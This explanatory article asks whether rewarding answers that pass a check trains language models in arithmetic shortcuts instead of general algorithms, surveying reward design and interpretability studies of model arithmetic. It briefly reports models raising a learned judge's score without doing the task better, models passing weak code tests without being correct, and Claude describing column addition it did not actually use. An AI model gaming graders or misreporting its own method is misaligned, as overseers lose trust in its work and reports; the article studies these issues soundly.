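# Does rewarding plausible-looking answers train shortcuts instead of algorithms?

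## What is the difference between a shortcut and an algorithm, and what does a grader see?

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that pass a check, which usually covers only the answer and not how the model reached it. A model can therefore earn reward with a shortcut, a rule that happens to work on the training questions, as well as with an algorithm, a method that works on every question of that kind. Arithmetic is a convenient place to study the difference because the right answers are not in dispute and the general methods are well known.

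Suppose two pupils add 348 and 279. The first uses column addition, starting at the right: 8 + 9 is 17, so she writes 7 and carries 1; 4 + 7 + 1 is 12, so she writes 2 and carries 1; 3 + 2 + 1 is 6. Her answer is 627. The second uses two rules of thumb. He rounds each number to the nearest ten and gets 350 + 280, so the answer is near 630. The last digits, 8 and 9, add to 17, so the answer ends in 7. He picks 627, the number nearest to 630 that ends in 7. A teacher who looks only at the answers gives both pupils full marks.

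The rounding rule fails whenever the two rounding errors together come to more than 5. For 346 + 277, the estimate is again 630 and the answer has to end in 3, so the rule picks 633, but the true sum is 623. Of the hundred possible pairs of last digits, the rule gives the right answer for 69, a tie between two candidates for 10 and a wrong answer for 21. It would get every sum right on a worksheet where all the numbers ended in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2. With longer numbers, the failure shows up quickly. For 34,712 + 28,236, the rule gives 62,998 instead of 62,948, which has the right length, the right last digit and only one digit wrong.

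"Near 630" and "ends in 7" are heuristics, rules that give or narrow down the answer for some inputs but may fail on others. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind, whatever its size. A shortcut is a heuristic that earns high reward on the training examples but fails when a feature it relies on changes, so whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the training examples. The rounding rule is a shortcut on the worksheet with the convenient endings. Sums with other endings, or with five-digit numbers, are off-distribution for that worksheet, meaning they differ systematically from the training examples.

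In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the researchers removed the link between shape and position. It had learned to use position and ignore shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller. Since those pictures fit all three rules (shape, position and pixel count), a high score on similar pictures could not show whether the network had learned the intended one, shape.

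Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of a picture alike, could not have learned this shortcut. The examples make a shortcut possible, but whether a network learns it also depends on the network's design.

### Inside the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the list. The layers contain neurons, each a single value that grows large when the input fits some pattern and then shifts the layer's output in a fixed direction. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every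 possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

Most of the model's abilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. For example, pretraining rewards the model for making "627" likely after "348 + 279 =", regardless of how it computes the answer.

To find out how a model reaches its answer, researchers look for a circuit, the subset of the model's components that carries out a particular task. They test it by ablation, switching off part of the model to see what depends on it. Nikankin and colleagues used such methods and found that the models they studied answered short sums with a "bag of heuristics" rather than column addition or a memorised table.

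That finding concerns answers that a model gives at once. A model can also write out its working first, which researchers call chain of thought. When Llama3-8B answers "627" directly, the whole calculation has to fit into one pass through its layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without written steps, the number of layers caps the number of operations a model can do one after another, while T written steps raise the cap to T. Each written token can serve as working memory for the steps that follow, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) with no bound on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model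 of a general computer. In principle, it can therefore carry out any algorithm.

These results concern what a network could compute, but training may not find it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% right, and enlarging it from two layers to twelve did not help. Another two-layer model first trained on examples that included the partial products and running sums, which the researchers then removed a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. That model got 100% right without writing out any working. A direct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model used a heuristic. Two layers were enough for the full calculation, but training on answers alone did not find it.

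Written steps don't prove that a model is using an algorithm either. A model can write out the rounding rule as neatly as column addition, and a single written step can hide too much of the calculation. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that got the single-digit products right, but then had to add as many as nine terms in one step, and scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. The paper attributes this to the lack of depth. That is probably not the only cause, given the results Bai and colleagues got with two layers, although their model wrote its answer digit by digit from the right, which spread the addition over eight passes.

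### How a mark changes the model

Outcome grading scores a model's final output and ignores the steps behind it. Process grading scores the intermediate steps, either alone or along with the final answer. Outcome grading marked the six-layer model above wrong on every problem, even though most of its working was sound. The subject here is the opposite error, giving full marks to an unreliable method.

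A common form of outcome grading is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the output determines the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name. The program or model that assigns the score is called the verifier, and it can be very simple. For a set of grade-school word problems, the Tulu verifier extracted the last number in the response and gave 10 points if it matched the stored answer and zero otherwise. Under this rule, column addition, the rounding rule and a page of nonsense all get the same score if they end in "627".

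Training then repeats a short cycle, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out plainly. The model produces several solutions to one question, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and an update to the weights makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. The size of each push depends on the advantage, which is how far the reward of one output lies above or below the average for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which compares a group of sampled outputs and divides by the spread of their rewards:

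$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, used groups of 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 while each wrong one has about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions where nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, as *RePO* (2025) notes.

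With outcome grading, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an output. Suppose two of the four right answers came from column addition and two from the rounding rule. Every token in all four outputs gets +1.73, so on a single question the reward doesn't distinguish between the two methods. Training can still favor one method, either because the rounding rule gets other questions wrong or because equal advantages have different effects on outputs that started with different probabilities.

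Researchers often measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and estimated the chance that a random k of them include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

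averaged over the problems. With 20 successes in 200, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.66. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. For programs that is informative, since few programs pass a set of tests by luck. For short numerical answers it is less so. A heuristic that narrows a sum to five candidates and then guesses has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 89%, with no general method behind it.

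### What a grader may credit

The same output can get very different marks depending on how it is checked. The table shows the results of four kinds of check on the rounding rule's wrong answer to 34,712 + 28,236.

| What earns credit | How the check works | Mark for 62,998 (true sum 62,948) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact answer | Compare the whole answer with the stored one | 0 |
| Part of the answer | Count the digits that match | 0.8 |
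| The format | Look for a number in the required place | 1 |
| The impression on a judge | A person or another model rates the response | High, unless the judge redoes the sum |

An exact-match reward is 1 if the whole final answer is right and 0 otherwise. It is the strictest of the four, but it gives no training signal on questions that the model never gets right, because all rewards are 0 and so are all advantages. Partial credit, which rewards an answer that is right only in part, can provide a signal on those questions. Partial credit has also been used to measure performance. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier programming benchmark whose creators also reported the share of tests passed by programs that did not pass them all, because so few programs passed every test. Chen and colleagues avoided that number. They also found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones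 on a standard measure of text similarity to the reference solution.

A format reward gives credit for putting the output in the required form, whether or not the answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* combined an accuracy reward with an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between set markers. For mathematics and code, its developers avoided learned judges because they had seen models in large-scale training raise the judge's score without doing the task better. They still used learned judges for general requests, where they had no obvious alternative. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) observes that the quality of a research report depends on qualities such as insight, for which no stored answer exists.

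Automatic checks have a better reputation than judges, but they can also fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which a model finds solutions that pass the check without being correct, for example by exploiting weak tests of a program. A check can also reward a shortcut that produces a correct answer. When the rounding rule gives 627 for 348 + 279, the verifier is right to accept the answer, but the model may get the next sum wrong by using the same rule.

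### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about rewarding plausible answers combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: simple rules earn reward, training then favours them over a general method, and they persist and fail on inputs unlike the training data.

Whether a simple rule earns reward can largely be worked out by counting. With an exact-match reward and mixed last digits, the rounding rule earns full marks on at least 69% of three-digit sums. It earns more if the grader gives credit for each digit, and it earns full reward if the grader checks only the format. These results follow from the grader and the questions, whether or not any model uses the rule.

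On those same mixed sums, column addition earns full marks every time, so an exact-match reward favours the algorithm over the rounding rule, provided the model already produces column addition often enough for it to appear among the samples. If it never appears, training cannot reinforce it, and the rounding rule prevails. Geirhos and colleagues report that the usual training objective for image classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model is a different process, and whether it has the same tendency needs to be tested. The cleanest experiments would train the same model on the same questions with two different graders and check whether the general method becomes less common under one of them.

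Whether the model keeps using the shortcut and whether it fails off-distribution are further questions. A model might learn the rounding rule early and drop it when the sums get harder, or it might keep both methods and use column addition on long numbers. Answering these questions requires a test that distinguishes the methods, such as five-digit sums after training on three-digit ones, or a second round of training with a corrected grader. A high score on more three-digit sums with convenient endings would not answer them.

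## How do language models do arithmetic internally?

The current debate starts from the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. The model had to answer immediately with a single token.

### Finding the components that matter

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which holds the neurons and processes each position separately. The researchers used activation patching to find out which of these components matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on a prompt such as "226 - 68 =" and then on an unrelated one such as "21 + 17 =", saving every component's output from the second run. Then they repeated the first run, replacing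 one component's output with its saved output. They counted the component as important if this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely.

Llama3-8B used very few of its attention heads for arithmetic. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication took twenty. In all four operations, the same three heads copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position (the "=" sign), one head for each. The MLPs at that position then produced the answer. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states could read off the right answer only at the final position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

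To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and measured what was left. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Let $NL$ be the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

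where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is a model in which averages replace every component. The circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. This is not an accuracy. It means that the circuit preserves nearly all of the right answer's standing among the candidates.

The circuit is even smaller when measured in single neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the arithmetic right. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

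### How "226 - 68 =" becomes 158

Neurons in the first layer respond to simple properties of each number. One responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy this information to the final position, where neurons in later layers respond to patterns in one or both numbers. Neurons that respond to a pattern in one number, such as whether the first is even, mostly prepare features for the layers that follow. Neurons that respond to both numbers can directly raise the scores of particular answers. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 activates for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

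That rule leaves 31 candidates, so other rules have to narrow them down. The table adds two more rules, one for results that end in 8 and one for results with a 5 in the tens place. These two illustrate a type of rule found in the model, and the equal weights are a simplification.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
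| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single rule picks out 158, but 158 gets the most support from the rules combined. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, in which the rules work side by side, in no particular order, and each contributes a little.

They sorted the rules into five types: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical numbers and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results. One subtraction neuron responds when the two numbers are equal and promotes the answer 0. Another responds to results divisible by 8, and the answers it promotes most strongly include 192, 384 and 288. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The matching was fairly generous, because it required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the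 prompts the rule covers. The procedure could also try many ranges and remainders, so the 91% figure wouldn't be very convincing without the ablations.

### Switching the rules off

In the first ablation experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched one rule, then tested the model on 200 prompts it had previously answered correctly, 100 to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applied fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. The damage was only partial because some neurons do not respond to every prompt their rule covers, and because several unrelated rules support each answer.

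In the second experiment, the researchers used each prompt to work out which rules should apply to the sum, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply.

In Llama3-8B, the damage depended on properties such as whether the first number was even, which play no special role in column subtraction. A memorised table would probably have failed on isolated sums instead, while losing the borrowing step in column subtraction should have ruined every problem that needs borrowing and spared the rest.

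Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right, so the bag of heuristics works well but not perfectly. The researchers compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together contributed less to the right answer's score. This suggests that the model fails because the combined contribution is too weak, not because too few rules apply. The difference in contribution was slight, so this explanation is tentative.

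The heuristic account describes when a neuron responds, but not how the model works out that its condition for responding is met. A neuron that responds whenever the result lies between 150 and 180, for example, must already have combined the two numbers in some way. The accounts that find more structure mostly address this step.

### One path for the size, another for the last digit

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum as near 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other computes the exact last digit of the sum, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. The model combines the two results to get 95.

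This closely resembles the second pupil's rounding rule. The last-digit path also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as column addition does. But for the tens, column addition carries a 1 and adds it to 3 and 5, while Claude estimates the total.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The same features were active as before, so the explanation was wrong. A model learns to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learns to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its method. A grader that read the explanation would have credited Claude with using column addition.

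The model also used the table entry for 6 and 9 in text that wasn't written as a sum. The entry was active when the model predicted an end time in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. It was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation from the volume number, 36, and the journal's founding date (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A heuristic, in the sense used here, can therefore apply in many different contexts and still supply only one digit of the answer.

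Other models seem to split the computation in a similar way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes models in which the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single mechanism that could produce both the approximate size and the last digit of a sum. They call it the Clock algorithm, the name earlier researchers gave to a method they found in very small networks.

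A dial with ten marks, 0 to 9, spaced 36 degrees apart, can give the last digit of a sum without an addition table. To add 36 and 59, the dial uses their last digits, 6 and 9, which are at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, and the mark at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 95. A dial with a hundred marks, spaced 3.6 degrees apart, gives both digits of this sum. On that dial, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees, and they add up to 342 degrees, the mark for 95.

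On the large dial, an error of a few degrees changes the answer. The small dial tolerates errors ten times as large, but cannot tell 95 from 85. A model that uses both can take the rough position from one and the exact last digit from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark found dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, along with a component that simply grows with the number and could separate 21 from 121. They describe a number $a$ by nine values:

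$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A value that goes round in circles while also moving forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw.

To test whether models use this representation, they gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Then they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in a reconstruction of the original number built from only the nine values. This raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original state and 3.09 for a reconstruction from powers of $a$. The effect vanished when they fitted the helix to numbers in scrambled order.

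In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that does the adding. They suspect that the model uses the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

which gives the position of the combined angle from the positions of the separate ones, but this is still a conjecture.

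When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The researchers attribute these errors to the final step, where the ten-mark dial promotes every number with the right last digit and the model sometimes picks one that is 10 above or below the correct answer. They rejected a failure to carry as the explanation for the low answers because these were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

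Both research teams studied GPT-J, and to some extent they seem to be describing the same neurons, one team as an algorithm and the other as a bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to the sum's position on the ten-mark dial will respond to every result with a particular last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a pattern rule. The Clock account explains where that pattern comes from, but it fits GPT-J best. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum accounted for less of the model's behaviour, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses modified or additional methods. They also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. The Clock is therefore a uniform procedure for sums of small numbers, but nobody has shown that it works for numbers of any size, as an algorithm in the sense used here must.

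### Do the rules depend on how the question looks?

A rule that worked for "226 - 68 =" but not for the same subtraction in a word problem would be a very narrow shortcut. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the neurons important for arithmetic in three Llama models, using problems written in symbols, in words and in Python code. The format affected accuracy. On multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B got 96.9% right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

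The model nevertheless relies on many of the same neurons in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When the researchers switched off the shared neurons, performance collapsed, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. For problems the model got right in one format and wrong in another, they then copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications.

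The donor run used the same two numbers, and these neurons sit in the layers where the answer emerges, so the transplant may have repaired the failed runs by carrying over the answer itself. The result does show that the failed runs went wrong at or before these neurons and that the later processing still worked. It is weaker evidence that the neurons apply the same rules in each format, and the other evidence for that is mixed. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, although partial agreement was well above chance.

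Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, reached a compatible result with five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate with numerals and with number words, but different circuits to calculate an expression and to spell it out. Neither study settles whether the shared mechanism is an algorithm, but both are evidence that the heuristics are not just reactions to a particular notation.

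### Signs of intermediate steps

An algorithm such as column addition produces intermediate results, so another approach is to look for those inside the model. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. By layer 19 of 32, the probes detected carries at the units, tens and hundreds places of three-digit additions almost perfectly. They reliably distinguished the individual digits of the result only after about layer 28.

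Yan takes this as evidence of structured computation, and it does suggest that the model does more than look up a stored answer. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The order in which the probes could read each quantity is also odd for column addition, which produces the digits first and the complete sum last. By layer 19, probes could tell which of ten neighbouring sums was right. They could read the carries at the same point, but could not separate the digits until well after that.

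Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, read off the token each layer's state would produce if that layer were the last. They compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which got 79% of their larger additions right, with GPT-2 XL, which got none. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the right answer began to emerge around layers 35 to 40 of 44 for larger sums and as early as layer 26 for small ones. Attention supplied the numbers and the MLPs combined them. The researchers did not find this split in GPT-2 XL.

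This method often revealed only one of the two numbers. The researchers suggest that the model works like a function that takes one number as its input and gradually transforms the other. This is possible, but the second number might have been present in a form that their method could not detect. The late arrival of the answer doesn't show whether the model uses a bag of heuristics or a rotation, since both would produce it. The study mostly shows where the computation happens in two models that are now quite old.

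### What changes when every digit is a token

All the evidence for the bag of heuristics comes from models that represent a number such as 158 as one token. Column subtraction works on separate digits, which these models do not receive. They also have to produce the whole answer at once. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for models that use one token per digit.

Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, reads and writes numbers in this way. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had it add three ten-digit numbers, 10,000 times. It writes the answer from the left, so at each digit it has to anticipate the carry from columns that it has not yet written out. The researchers propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

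$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so for the hundreds digit $\Phi$ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

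This works well as long as the estimate is accurate enough. Suppose it is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, the value that best fitted the model's errors. When $\Phi$ is 1.51, the nearest whole number is about ten standard deviations away, so the carry is almost certain to be right. For 193 + 163 + 143, the tens column adds up to 19 and the units to 9, so $\Phi$ is 1.99. The correct carry is still 1, but an overestimate of just 0.01 makes it 2 and turns 499 into 599. The formula predicts this would happen about 42% of the time.

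As predicted, Qwen3-4B's errors clustered where $\Phi$ was near a whole number and almost disappeared halfway between whole numbers. The theoretical curve explained about 80% of the variation in the error rate. The researchers could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its internal state along the direction associated with a higher or lower carry.

Another test examined the column sum and the carry separately. On its own, the model got 86.3% of the digits right. The researchers decoded the column sum from its internal state, combined it with the true carry and used the result to correct suspicious digits, which raised accuracy to 96.0%. Using the true column sum and a decoded carry instead raised it only to 90.5%. So the model's internal state usually contains the correct column sum but represents the carry less reliably.

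This study probably changes the dispute more than any other from 2026. Qwen3-4B appears to separate column sums from carries, as column addition does, so "bag of heuristics" looks like a poor description of the whole process. But the model only estimates the carry, and the estimate fails predictably when long runs of digits to the right leave it close to a threshold. The estimate is a heuristic within a procedure that otherwise resembles an algorithm. The evidence is limited because much of it comes from probes on the final layer, and Wen and colleagues did not trace the circuit that produces the carry estimate.

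### The heuristics came before any reward for right answers

None of this evidence shows that outcome grading produces heuristics. In the clearest cases it couldn't have, because GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B learned arithmetic by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues deliberately used models without extra training on arithmetic. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also reports that pretraining is crucial to the mechanism it describes.

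Nikankin and colleagues tracked how the heuristics formed in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. They examined one copy every 10,000 steps, starting with the first that had usable arithmetic, at step 23,000 of 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each stage, heuristics that survived to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They also found no sign of grokking, the sudden late switch to a general method that some small networks show.

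However, Pythia-6.9B is bad at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right in their tests. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of those problems had the answer 0. We may not learn much about how a more capable model develops from the training history of one that never learned to subtract.

Pretraining would favour rules of this kind because each one reduces the loss by itself, well before the model can reliably give the right answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. On "226 - 68 =", a model that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999 has a loss of about 6.9. A rule that places the answer between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates and reduces the loss to about 3.4. Adding a second rule, that the answer ends in 8, leaves only 158, 168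 and 178 and reduces the loss to about 1.1. This explanation is consistent with the gradual build-up in Pythia, although the checkpoint study did not test it as a cause.

So the model already has heuristics when reinforcement learning begins. Finding heuristics after reward training is therefore not evidence that the training produced them. Showing that would require comparing the model before and after the training.

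### When imperfect steps form a chain

Most of these findings concern a single calculation, and models are much worse at chaining calculations internally. Baeumel and colleagues also gave GPT-NeoX-20B problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 - 48, and it got at most 12% right. Its accuracy on larger two-number problems was 79% for addition and 95% for subtraction, so doing the two steps separately should have worked about 75% of the time. In 62% of the three-number problems, the researchers could detect at most one of the three numbers reaching the final position.

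Written working avoids that bottleneck, because the model can write down 91 before it subtracts 48. But every written step still depends on the kind of machinery described above, and small error rates add up. If each step is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, a chain of $n$ steps is right with probability $p^n$. With 99% per step and 40 steps, that is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

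A model that gets 97% of steps right, which is Llama3-8B's rate for single additions, would get about 30% of 40-step chains right. To get 99% of the chains right, it would need to get about 99.975% of the steps right.

Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of the model's written steps. Column addition needs only carries and one-digit sums, which fit in a table of a hundred entries. A model that has memorised those entries perfectly can carry out a general algorithm in writing while using only lookups internally. If its written steps are as large as 226 - 68, it relies on the bag of heuristics for each one.

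The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Qwen3-4B's errors clustered at particular carries, and Llama3-8B's failures seem to come from rules whose effect is too weak on particular prompts. A model that always fails on the same 1% of steps and never on the others would still get about 67% of random 40-step problems right on average. But it would get any one problem right every time or wrong every time, so sampling the same working again would not help.

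## Which parts of an answer can be right without the full calculation?

The product 48 × 39 is 1872, but two heuristics give parts of that answer without long multiplication. The last digit must be 2, because 8 × 9 = 72 and the tens in 48 and 39 cannot affect the last digit. The product lies between 40 × 30 = 1200 and 50 × 40 = 2000, so it has four digits and begins with 1. Together, the heuristics leave 80 candidates: 1202, 1212 and so on up to 1992.

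A random pick from the 80 is exactly right one time in 80. A grader that gives credit for each digit would award far more than that. The first and last digits are always right, the hundreds digit is right one time in eight and the tens digit one time in ten, so the average mark is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{10} + 1}{4} \approx 0.56$$

Two more rules, both about remainders, are enough to identify the answer. Dividing 48 and 39 by 9 leaves a remainder of 3 each time, and 3 × 3 = 9, so the product is a multiple of 9. This narrows the candidates to nine. Dividing 48 and 39 by 11 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves 2 when divided by 11, so the product must also leave 2. Of the nine candidates, only 1872 does.

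The rule about 9 raises the chance of an exact answer from 1 in 80 to 1 in 9. The average per-digit mark stays at 0.56 because 1872 is the only one of the nine remaining candidates with an 8 in the hundreds place or a 7 in the tens place.

Together, the last digit and the two remainders determine the product modulo 990 (10 × 9 × 11), so any two numbers that pass all three tests differ by a multiple of 990. The range from 1200 to 2000 is 800 wide, so it can contain only one such number. The range and the three tests also identify the product for every pair of two-digit numbers whose tens digits add up to 8 or less. They don't identify 98 × 97, which is 9506, because 8516 is also in the right range, ends in 6 and leaves the same remainders. For 4,821 × 3,967, the range is 8 million wide and about 8,080 candidates pass.

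A combination of heuristics can therefore answer every training question exactly as long as the numbers stay small, and an exact-match grader would give it the same score as long multiplication. It would become an algorithm if it used more remainders as the numbers grew. For 4,821 × 3,967, adding the remainders on division by 7, 13, 17 and 19 would be enough to get the exact product.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

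Long multiplication works through 48 × 39 in columns, starting from the right.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 × 9 = 72 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 9 + 8 × 3 = 60 | 7 | 67 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The units digit depends on one product and the tens digit on three. The first digit depends on all four in principle, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it. It isn't always enough, since 316 × 316 is 99,856 and 317 × 317 is 100,489. A middle digit depends on several products, and a rough estimate helps little. For example, an estimate within 5% of 1872 doesn't narrow down the tens digit at all.

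*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much knowing certain digits of a multiplication question reduces the uncertainty about each digit of the product. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, their last digits determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits remove 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. The same pairs remove only about 10% of the uncertainty about the second-to-last and second digits, respectively. The paper lists no pair that removes even 1% of the uncertainty about any of the four middle digits. GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models often got the first digits, the last digits or the size of a product right when the whole answer was wrong.

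The accuracy of trained models follows the same pattern. Deng, Li and colleagues (*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, 2024) trained the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy was over 95% for digits at both ends of the answer but as low as 10% in the middle, the same as guessing a digit at random. Training on ten times as many examples did not remove the dip.

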